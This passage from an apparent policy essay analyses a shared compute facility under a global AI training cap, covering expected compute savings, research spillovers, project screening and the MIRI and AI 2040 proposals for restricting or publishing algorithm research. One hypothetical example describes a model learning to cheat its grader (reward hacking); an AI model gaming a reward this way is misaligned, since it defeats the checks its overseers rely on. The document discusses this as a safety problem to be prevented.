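S = a × p × F × (1 − 1/g)

Here a is the additionality, p is the chance that the developer adopts the method in a large run, F is the size of that run without the method, and g is the gain. If the method works equally well at that scale, the developer needs 4.55 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same performance and saves about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

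Now suppose that a and p are both 10%. For a single project, an additionality of 10% means a one-in-ten chance that nobody else would have found the method in time. The 10% chance of adoption could combine an 80% chance that the developer has access to the result, a 50% chance that it can make the method work, and a 25% chance that large runs resume before the method is obsolete. The expected saving is then:

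0.1 × 0.1 × (4.5 × 10²⁵) = 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The expected saving is about 450 times the grant. At MIRI's estimate of $1 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, the grant would be worth about $1,000 and the expected saving about $450,000.

| Additionality | Chance of adoption | Expected saving (FLOP) | Multiple of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 45,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,300 |
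| 10% | 10% | 4.5 × 10²³ | 450 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.045 |

The expected saving from the discovery is zero if either additionality or the chance of adoption is zero. A frontier developer that used the facility for work it would have done anyway would still free about 10²¹ FLOP on its own chips, but not 450 times that amount.

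The example assumes the project succeeded, but most research projects don't find a better training method. If one project in a hundred does, the average saving per project falls from 450 times the grant to 4.5 times, and if one in a thousand does, it falls below the grant. The calculation also counts only one large run. If ten developers used the method for runs of the same size, they would save ten times as much.

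The gain could also change with scale. It might disappear in large runs and save nothing, or grow from 1.1-fold to 1.5-fold and save a third of the compute. Savings from several discoveries can't simply be added, because each new method applies to a run whose compute the others have already reduced. Two independent 1.1-fold gains together save 17.4% of the compute, slightly less than twice the 9.1% that each saves alone.

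### Would the research have happened anyway?

Nobody has measured additionality at a shared AI facility under a cap, but economists have studied it for decades in other public research programmes. They usually ask whether public support leads firms to spend more of their own money on research ("crowding in") or less ("crowding out").

Fornaro (2026) reviews this work in *The impact of R&D policies*. He describes an earlier survey in which around 60% of studies found crowding in. Another group combined 52 firm-level studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They rejected crowding out, but found that private research responded only weakly to support. Fornaro relies mainly on more recent studies and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that grants and tax credits generally add to total research rather than merely replace private funding.

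The effect depends on who receives the support. *Are “Complementary Policies” Substitutes?* (Pless, 2019) studied British firms that could receive both research grants and tax credits. A higher tax credit made grants considerably more effective at raising research spending in small firms, but halved the effect of grants in larger ones. One plausible explanation is that large firms can already pay for most of the projects they want to do, so additional support adds less.

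If the same pattern holds for compute, a frontier developer that used the facility would mostly free its own chips for other work, while a university group without a cluster would do research it couldn't otherwise do. Excluding frontier developers would prevent them from freeing chips and leave the facility to the users whose research is least likely to happen without it. But frontier developers could still read what those users publish.

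Companies might also relabel their work to qualify. A study of Chinese tax incentives, cited in Fornaro's review, found that firms increased their research but also reclassified a good deal of other spending as research. A company with access to a shared facility could describe experiments for its next product as basic science.

Studies of research spending may overstate additionality in AI, because a project that happened only because of the funding can still produce a discovery that another team would have made. When many teams work on the same problem, another might find the answer only a few months later. A head start of that length would hardly matter under a long cap, since both teams would have finished well before large runs resumed, but it could matter a lot if the cap collapsed suddenly. Additionality would be higher if states restricted algorithm research everywhere except at the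 facility, because fewer outside teams would be looking for the same methods.

### Do the results reach the richest laboratories?

Economic research offers stronger evidence on spillovers. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues used a change in the size limits for British research tax relief to compare firms just inside and just outside the more generous scheme. The relief raised research and patenting at the firms that received it for up to seven years. It also increased innovation at other firms working on similar technologies.

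Spillovers can reach well beyond the original project. One study that Fornaro describes looked at US Department of Energy research grants to small companies and found that later patents citing the companies' work came from quite distant subjects and from other countries. Another found that medical research grants also benefited fields they hadn't targeted. A third followed firms over 70 years and found much larger spillovers from public than from private research.

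Workers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Studies in Argentina and Sweden found that firms did better after hiring workers from subsidized companies. A frontier developer could likewise hire a facility's best users, who would bring practical knowledge that their papers leave out.

But spillovers are not guaranteed, and Fornaro's earlier study of Finnish research grants found no significant ones. They can also be slow. In one American study, public research outside defence took more than eight years to raise productivity, though AI methods can spread much faster.

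Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether AI companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. One way they try is by copying what they learn from gossip, from researchers who change jobs, and from what the leaders publish. Google DeepMind disclosed few details at first when it released AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, but a small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months.

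Ideas and people also move from poorer laboratories to richer ones. Leading companies follow academic research and can study open models in detail. Epoch AI notes that researchers often leave universities for companies with more compute. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Laboratories with little compute also have a strong reason to look for methods that use less of it, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with several notable ones.

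Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because both sides can copy. If everyone gains equally from a published method, the developer with more compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Open publication by a shared facility could therefore improve its users' models without bringing them closer to the frontier.

Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. A year at the thousand-chip facility would cost about 0.5% or less of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. By this estimate, the facility would raise a large developer's value by less than 0.2%. However, the estimate describes the average effect of ordinary research and is of little use for judging the effect of a rare discovery like the Transformer.

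Epoch AI also points out that the developers with the most compute made many of the largest advances themselves, including scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. A facility might therefore account for only a small share of future progress, even if frontier developers adopted every useful result it produced.

A shared facility could save frontier developers some experiments by publishing its own, especially if it included the failures. Denain and Wu note a similar effect among competitors: one that learned from the leaders what works could replicate their results for a fraction of the cost. The evidence that followers save much this way is mixed. MiniMax spent a relatively high share of its spending on final runs, which suggests that it skipped some of the exploration, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

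### If the cap is permanent

If everyone obeyed a permanent cap, there would be no later frontier run to subsidize. New methods would instead improve the models people could train below the limit, though they would also help anyone who did secretly break the rules.

Scher and colleagues explain that if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall below a single H100 after three years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A sudden advance could have the same effect with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would lower the threshold from 16 H100s to about two.

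Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests strongly favouring scale-dependent methods, because small covert projects couldn't use them. But these methods would also help frontier developers most if the cap ended.

### If the cap ends

MIRI intends its halt to be temporary, although it might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

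When a cap ends, developers can apply everything they have learned to their first large run. Suppose frontier runs had reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the cap began, and developers still had the chips for a run of that size five years later. Under the earlier assumptions about software progress, methods would have improved 6.5-fold if experimental compute stayed flat, or 243-fold at a steady pace of threefold a year. The first run after the cap would have an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁷ or 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, measured against the methods available when the cap began. Without a cap, developers would have introduced these improvements over a series of models and could have learned from the problems with each one.

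Forethought describes a similar danger in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 but let the supply of chips keep growing. Companies could research new algorithms if they published them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a state breaking the agreement could adopt all the banned methods almost at once.

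The extra chips would make this worse. Under Plan A, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought calculates from the AI Futures Project's own estimates that an intelligence explosion would then run 25 times faster, taking about two weeks instead of a year. This would also make the agreement less stable, because a state that feared a rival's secret project would have a reason to start its own first.

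Forethought leans towards starting with the reverse arrangement, which would stop chip production and let software improve slowly. If the agreement broke down, there would be less unused compute to exploit. States could also switch to adding chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they had already built. The main drawbacks are that new software can leak to covert projects, and that models improved mainly through software may be harder to oversee. A shared facility fits this arrangement fairly well if the world's supply of chips is also fixed. A limit on run size alone doesn't keep the chip supply fixed, so new methods and new chips could accumulate together.

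A subsidy to future training may be harmless if states lift the cap because they have met MIRI's conditions, since the stored methods would then make a carefully monitored project cheaper. The danger is greatest if the cap collapses before those conditions are met. Leaders might end the cap themselves if they feared that a covert project was close to building superintelligence.

How many improvements accumulate during a pause for use in the next large run also depends on what researchers do in the meantime. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to improve security and alignment. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, added that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. Researchers who change fields produce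 fewer improvements for the next large run, as would a facility that devoted most of its computing time to medicine or safety.

### The case for open access

Access to computing could persuade states to join the agreement, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses as incentives. The benefit of wider membership might outweigh a good deal of subsidy. Suppose the offer brought in enough states to lower the chance of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from 25% to 20%. Expected frontier compute would fall by 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as 55 successful projects like the one in the example would be expected to save. The comparison is rough because preventing a run isn't the same as reducing the compute it needs. Scher and colleagues also expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, with sanctions available if necessary, so the facility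 might change few governments' decisions.

Training a valuable scientific model can take far less compute than the limit allows. By Epoch AI's estimates, AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and RoseTTAFold about 1.4 × 10²¹. Neither was large enough to need approval under the MIRI draft. The thousand-chip facility could have trained RoseTTAFold in about an hour. Larger medical models might qualify for one of the draft's exceptions.

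Brazil's public agricultural research suggests that funding work on local problems can produce research that mostly would not have happened otherwise. The government began setting up agricultural research centres in the 1970s. According to a study in Fornaro's review, they produced new research on Brazilian soils and crops without crowding out work at other institutions. Farm productivity rose most in places with ecological conditions similar to those the centres studied. A facility that supported models for neglected languages might have similarly local benefits. A frontier developer could add the resulting text to its training data, but this would probably improve its model mostly in those languages. The developer would save far more from a more efficient training method that worked for any language.

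Safety research is harder to separate from frontier development. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. Its projection assumes that safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as direct work on them would. On that assumption, a thousand-chip facility devoted entirely to safety would contribute as much as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of capabilities research each year. That figure excludes the benefits of the safety research itself.

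Turning researchers away might not stop their work either. Another study in Fornaro's review found that after large cuts in federal funding, American university researchers published less but patented more, probably because they turned to private funding. AI researchers who couldn't use a shared facility might join a frontier developer, where their discoveries would go directly into its models. Others would run the same experiments on their own small clusters, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. If the facility mainly replaced such work, it would add little to frontier training, and inspectors could watch the experiments there.

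## What could a facility screen besides run size?

A shared facility could check a project's total compute, purpose, methods or results as well as the size of its training runs. Most of these checks require someone to judge whether the research would make AI models more capable in general, which is hard because one project can make models more capable, safer and more useful for a particular job at once.

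### One project, several purposes

Suppose a team trains a small model to calculate drug doses for hospitals. The team writes a set of problems and a program that grades the answers. The model learns to cheat the grader, which is called reward hacking, and the team finds a way to prevent it. The project is a medical application, but it is also safety research because reward hacking is a safety problem. A frontier developer could use the technique to train its own model on far more tasks.

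In its August proposals for slowing American AI companies, the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research. Researchers know more about their own work than a regulator does, and most projects probably contribute to both safety and capabilities.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmark results follow general capability. They gave each of several dozen language models a capability score based on standard benchmarks, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results followed capability closely. For example, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They did worse on safety tests of hazardous knowledge, because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.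 Ren and colleagues proposed that safety researchers concentrate on goals they can measure separately from general capability.

A facility could borrow this test and ask applicants to show that their measure of safety doesn't simply rise with capability. But the correlations are calculated across finished models, which differ in size and training data, and they don't show what an individual project would do. A new technique could make models more truthful without improving anything else, even though truthfulness usually rises with capability. A project whose safety measure passes the test could also produce a faster optimizer.

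Existing computing programmes mostly screen for things that are easier to judge. Applicants to the US National AI Research Resource pilot and to EuroHPC describe their research, justify the computing time they want and show that they are eligible. EuroHPC also expects the research to have a civilian purpose. Governments didn't set up either programme to hold back frontier AI, so neither has much reason to reject a project that might help a frontier developer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, lends its cluster to safety researchers, so it has to decide what counts as safety. A small cluster with a narrow mission can turn down doubtful cases, but a facility that served all of science under a global cap would have to rule on them.

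### Budgets for whole projects

A facility could set a total compute budget for each project, which wouldn't require it to judge the project's purpose. It would add up the compute a project uses in a year, including failed runs, and stop the project when it reaches its allowance. It wouldn't need to read any code, because it could estimate the FLOP from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The table shows the yearly output of a thousand H100s, about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided into equal budgets.

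| Yearly budget per project (FLOP) | Number of projects | Past work that would fit | Past work that wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 12,500 | the original transformer experiments | AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold |
| 10²² | 1,250 | AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold | Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 |
| 10²³ | 125 | Meta's scaling experiments, Moonlight | the Chinchilla scaling laws |

The figures leave out most failed experiments, so the real projects would have needed somewhat larger budgets. Even so, the table shows that a budget can stop large scaling studies and the later tests that persuade a developer to trust a new method. It is much less effective at stopping inventions, since most of those in Barnett's catalogue would fit within 10²² FLOP. The smallest budget would rule out both protein models but allow the transformer.

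Smaller budgets also wouldn't reduce the total amount of research, because the facility would divide the same chips among more projects. To stop groups from splitting a large project into ten small ones, staff could treat projects that share code, data or authors as one, but this would penalize researchers who collaborate openly.

### Reviewing the purpose of a project

A review panel could reject applications that aim to improve general-purpose models. This would catch projects with obvious aims, such as the speed contest that produced Muon, where the goal was to train a language model faster.

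The transformer would have been harder to screen out. Its inventors tested it on translation, a specific and useful application, so a panel in 2017 would probably have approved the project. Applicants also learn to describe their work in terms a panel will approve, just as some Chinese companies relabelled other spending as research to get tax relief.

Reviewers might do better to ask what a developer with far more compute could do with the result. The AI Futures Project describes a version of this for safety research inside companies. Third-party auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any resulting capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust how much safety research it requires based on the size of that gain.

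Such estimates are easier to make after a project has produced results than before it starts, but they would still be rough. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the transformer was rough even with hindsight, and a panel would have less evidence about an unfamiliar design.

### Lists of approved methods

Inspectors could compare a project's code with a list of permitted methods instead of judging the project's purpose. Scher and colleagues propose this for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need approval under the MIRI draft. If a run used an unfamiliar algorithm, that would be evidence that someone had done restricted research, possibly somewhere else, so the list would help inspectors detect research they couldn't observe directly.

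A shared facility could also apply the list to smaller runs, where most inventions get their first test. Muon would have failed the check in 2024 because it was new. Moonshot later improved Muon by adding weight decay, an old technique that would surely have been on the list, so inspectors would have had to decide whether a new combination of approved parts was itself approved.

Many useful projects contain no new method. A team could run scaling experiments on a standard transformer, select better web pages or build reinforcement-learning environments, and its code would pass a check against a list of approved training recipes. In Patel and Han's small models, newer data helped more than newer recipes, and such a list would have blocked the newer recipes but let the newer data through.

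The list would also hinder some safety research. Researchers may want to try training methods that make a model's reasoning easier to follow, and the AI Futures Project wants companies to be able to switch to algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Both kinds of method would need an exemption or a quick way to be added to the list, and each addition would require the judgement about capabilities that the list was supposed to replace.

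### Counting inference and controlling what leaves

Run-size limits usually ignore inference, so researchers can generate data for later training without using their allowance. A chip-time budget counts this inference automatically, and weights it more heavily than a FLOP formula would, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.

FinePhrase, the 486-billion-token dataset that Niklaus and colleagues made with a small model, took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 2ND formula. Its 14,700 H100-hours, counted at 40% of peak speed, come to 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. The dataset would fit within a limit of 10²² FLOP by the first measure but would be about twice the limit by the second. Reinforcement-learning environments would mostly fit by either measure. For example, checking 10,000 coding tasks would use about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP of chip-time, even at the slower speed typical of text generation.

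Compute is a poor guide to the value of this work, so the facility might also want to know what the inference was for. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than detecting training. Inspectors can usually tell when someone is creating a new model, but to find out whether an existing model is being used for AI research, they or their software have to read its output, so users would lose privacy. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, though it is unclear how much they miss. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and thinks auditors could learn to recognize AI research "with some iteration".

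A facility could also let users generate what they like but restrict what they can take away. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario for a slower path to superintelligence, research data centres would keep trained models, some datasets and some hyperparameters in a database that no human could read. They would also limit all outgoing information to about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for shares of that bandwidth.

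At that speed, copying a dataset the size of FinePhrase out of the facility would take about three weeks, assuming 4 bytes per token and a single user with all the bandwidth. A 9-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter would take 5 hours, and a short training script less than a second. The speed limit alone would therefore do little to protect the small models at a capped facility, and nothing to contain a new algorithm. Requiring datasets and environments to stay inside, where other users could still train on them, would do more to prevent users from stockpiling data for later runs. However, outside scientists then couldn't check a published result against the data behind it.

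### Lowering the limit every year

A fixed limit allows more capable models every year as methods improve. To hold capability roughly constant, the facility could divide the limit by the yearly rate of software progress, g. After t years, a limit that started at T₀ would be:

T = T₀/gᵗ

If g is 3, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP becomes a ban at about 4 × 10²¹ after five years.

| Software progress | Ban threshold after five years (FLOP) | Monitoring threshold after five years (FLOP) |
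|---|---|---|
| 6.5-fold in total | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| 2-fold a year | 3.1 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 3-fold a year | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10-fold a year | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |

In the first row, progress is assumed to start at threefold a year and slow because experimental compute stays flat. If progress slowed this way but the limit kept falling threefold a year, the limit would end up 37 times lower than necessary. At tenfold a year, the facility would have to ban a run that a single H100 could finish in seven hours.

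A fixed schedule is therefore risky, and adjusting the limit based on measurements would be safer. Each year, the facility could train a model at the current limit using the best known methods, test it on a range of benchmarks, and lower the limit if the scores had risen. The MIRI draft allows for something like this. Its technical body could test new models in secret to update the thresholds, and the body's director could make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days without the approval of the United States and China.

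Lowering the limit would restrict scientific users. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so if the limit fell threefold each year, a similar project would be legal after five years but illegal after six. Better methods might reduce the compute it needed, but improvements in language models don't always help with proteins.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training: more people can train a model of a given performance, and a given investment buys more performance. Lowering the limit on run size over time counteracts the second effect among people who obey the limit. It can't stop the first, because a group outside the facility would still need fewer chips each year to train the same model.

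A falling limit also would not make the facility's research less useful to frontier developers. Its users' models would stop improving, but anyone who later trained a larger model could still use the methods that forced the limit down.

### Which research MIRI would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts the research itself. Scher and colleagues name four areas:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed
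- training spread over many sites in a way that would let developers avoid monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body would classify restricted research as either "controlled" or "banned". States would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. Banned research would be illegal everywhere.

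The division would have to judge what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically." A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 is not a dramatic improvement, but a dozen independent gains of that size multiply to 3.1, about a year of progress at the historical rate. Scher and colleagues interpret the article broadly in their notes, writing that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including work on post-training and inference. They would also leave room to extend the ban to other approaches to AI, such as designs based on the brain.

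The draft forbids states from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research, or providing chips for it, so a jointly run centre that checked only the size of runs could put its members in breach of the agreement. But a shared centre would be a convenient place for controlled research, because inspectors would already be on site.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They argue that capabilities grow through both larger training runs and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. Steady algorithmic progress would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find, and a sudden breakthrough could shrink them without warning. They also argue that if a method other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks, on which current AI relies) succeeded with much less compute,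 monitoring chips would no longer offer any protection.

This last argument is the most speculative, since no rival approach has come close to deep learning, but a run-size limit does the least to address it. The argument from steady progress has more evidence, although a cap alone would stop the part of that progress that came from larger runs.

Most of the legal precedents concern military secrets. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they work for a private company. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from publishing or using their own inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. Scientists have sometimes restricted themselves too, as at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that prohibited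 some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

AI research differs from nuclear weapons research in that thousands of people already know how to do it and the equipment is ordinary. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

### How inspectors could find forbidden research

A single H100 is enough to repeat the original transformer experiments, so monitoring chips alone could not enforce a ban on algorithm research. Article IX would therefore let American and Chinese officials interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Each state would also need a domestic agency to explain the rules, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

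How practical this is depends on how many people inspectors would have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. If an interview took two hours, 80 full-time interviewers could see every conference attendee once a year. Interviewing ten million people would take more than 11,000 interviewers, and most of the interviews would be pointless.

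Article X adds protection for whistleblowers. States would have to offer them and their families asylum, forbid retaliation, and treat any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent them from reporting as void. If the evidence was credible, the United States and China could jointly order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips, but admit that a few people using common hardware might escape notice. Interviews could also scare people away from permitted work. A biologist who found a faster way to train a protein model might not know whether she had to report it, and could decide it was safest to tell no one.

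A government might also abuse a register of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft creates this danger but think the present course is more dangerous, because a few people controlling an aligned superintelligence would have almost unlimited power. Their argument depends on superintelligence being close, and someone who doubted that would see a definite loss of freedom in return for protection against an uncertain threat.

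### Publishing the results instead

The AI Futures Project would require publication where MIRI would forbid it, proposing that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counted as safety, because a company would have little reason to use this compute to improve its models. It would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

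The rule would start at a low share of the company's compute, for example 5%, so that using all of it for capabilities would do little harm. Companies could withhold some pre-approved code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see everything and make sure any progress in capabilities became public. If the rule produced useful safety research without too much capability progress, the government would raise the share to perhaps 25%.

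The exceptions exist because full disclosure could make the research worse. Safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, and companies would withhold their best code from any experiment in which they had to reveal it.

A duty to publish would do less to discourage capabilities research at a shared facility. Users wouldn't pay for the compute, so the research would cost them little even if competitors shared the benefit. Academic researchers usually want to publish anyway, and a faster training method would make their reputation, so the rule wouldn't deter them. It would mainly keep companies from using public chips to develop private methods, which is worthwhile but wouldn't reduce spillovers to frontier developers.

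Publication also removes only the inventor's advantage, not the advantage that the largest developers get from methods whose gain grows with scale.

### What AI 2040 would do about algorithms

The August proposals would require publication only for safety research, whereas *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would require it for nearly all AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Rodriguez and Cox that the first principle of its Plan A was to buy time, with some progress every year but no intelligence explosion.

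Plan A would slow algorithmic progress. The United States and China would directly limit how fast companies improved their algorithms, and would try to get most new capability from larger training runs. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of reinforcement-learning environments or software designed for particular chips. Companies would have to publish every new algorithm immediately, so they would have less reason to race for one.

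The *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls its preferred version "total research transparency". Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres, run experiments on the newest models and read the code for everyone else's experiments, but they could not copy the models. This is close to a shared facility with compulsory publication, except that it would allow frontier training.

The supplement compares this with two stricter arrangements. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a secure site, and the United States and China would release reports after removing sensitive parts. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers couldn't leave the site or communicate with the outside. The supplement's rough guesses are that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The figure for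 total transparency is below 100% because some progress takes the form of large datasets that would stay inside.

Even the strictest arrangement would therefore leave some risk of leaks. In the earlier example, a discovery was expected to save a frontier developer 450 times the original grant. If the chance of adoption fell in proportion to the leak rate, which drops from 67% to 14%, the expected saving would still be about 94 times the grant. These percentages describe frontier projects and come from people who say they aren't security experts, but any facility would face the same underlying problem, because a researcher can memorize an algorithm.

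Limits on algorithmic progress are also hard to administer. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it prefers cap-and-trade schemes, in which a regulator fixes a total and companies trade shares of it, but admits that these are harder to set up for algorithms. A regulator can count chips, but it would have to estimate the gain from each new algorithm before issuing a permit for it.

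### Secrecy or openness?

Publication makes a facility much easier to check. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a METR employee's experience of working without it on a report about the risks of losing control of AI. METR had to send AI companies a list of questions, each obviously connected to those risks, and couldn't just ask them to describe their training in detail. The companies could then remove whatever they liked. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the answers, and when more people saw the material, they raised many points the group had missed. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

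Secrecy would create the same difficulty at a shared facility. A few inspectors would have to recognize a dangerous method among thousands of experiments, without advice from most of the people who could understand it. With open records, rival teams and academics could look too, and they would have good reasons to report a competitor who broke the rules. According to Planned Obsolescence, governments are unlikely to require this much openness, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A system of third-party audits is more likely. A facility that owned its machines would be in a better position to audit than METR was, since it could refuse to run experiments unless it had access to the code.

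Publication also lets secret projects read the results. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Whoever held the remaining 1.5% could apply every published improvement to them. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it worries more about badly designed regulation than about secret projects, and thinks outside scrutiny would improve regulation.

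In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. Foreign researchers notice at once, and after a public argument the two governments agree to ban the technique. By then, anyone with hidden chips has seen the early results. A facility could reduce this problem by having reviewers check results before publication and withhold the few that looked dangerous. But the reviewers would again have to judge a method's value from small experiments, and the team that found it would already know how it worked.

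MIRI would avoid the problem by preventing the research, so there would be nothing to leak. The supplement to *AI 2040* also describes preventing new algorithmic secrets as its main protection against leaks. Both groups therefore agree that algorithms should improve more slowly, but they disagree about how much research should continue and who should see it.

### Critics of both approaches

Some critics think Plan A leaves algorithm research too free. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers who can communicate without restriction will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. He would allow only people with security clearances to work on advanced AI, and would have China and the United States station officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter objected that both governments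 would then know about the algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The project replied that restricting what researchers may say to each other would harm public understanding of the risks, but it was open to stricter rules if governments became willing to adopt them and the harm could be reduced.

Astral Codex Ten makes a related argument against trying to stop progress completely. Some easy measures could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, but halting it might take authoritarian-seeming methods or a general economic slowdown. The blog instead favors using the time that the easy measures would add, which it estimates at a few decades at most.

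In the same discussion, a contributor to *AI 2040* suggested a variant that would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, like the arrangement Forethought favours. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A shared facility would then spend less effort on judging projects and more on keeping the total number of chips small, which inspectors can verify far more easily.

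*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises Plan A's openness but objects that it has no procedure for deciding which research to ban. In the Chinese example, the American and Chinese presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a deal, and the article argues that international agreements exist to replace that kind of bargaining with rules. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but still considered case-by-case bargaining with full information an improvement on the present.

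The MIRI draft names the Research Controls division as the decision-maker, but the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. If they disagreed about a new training method, one veto could keep it off the banned list while researchers went on using it. A shared facility could avoid this by suspending disputed projects until both sides agreed. Either country could then hold up research for commercial reasons, so the facility would need a deadline for decisions and a third party to hear appeals.
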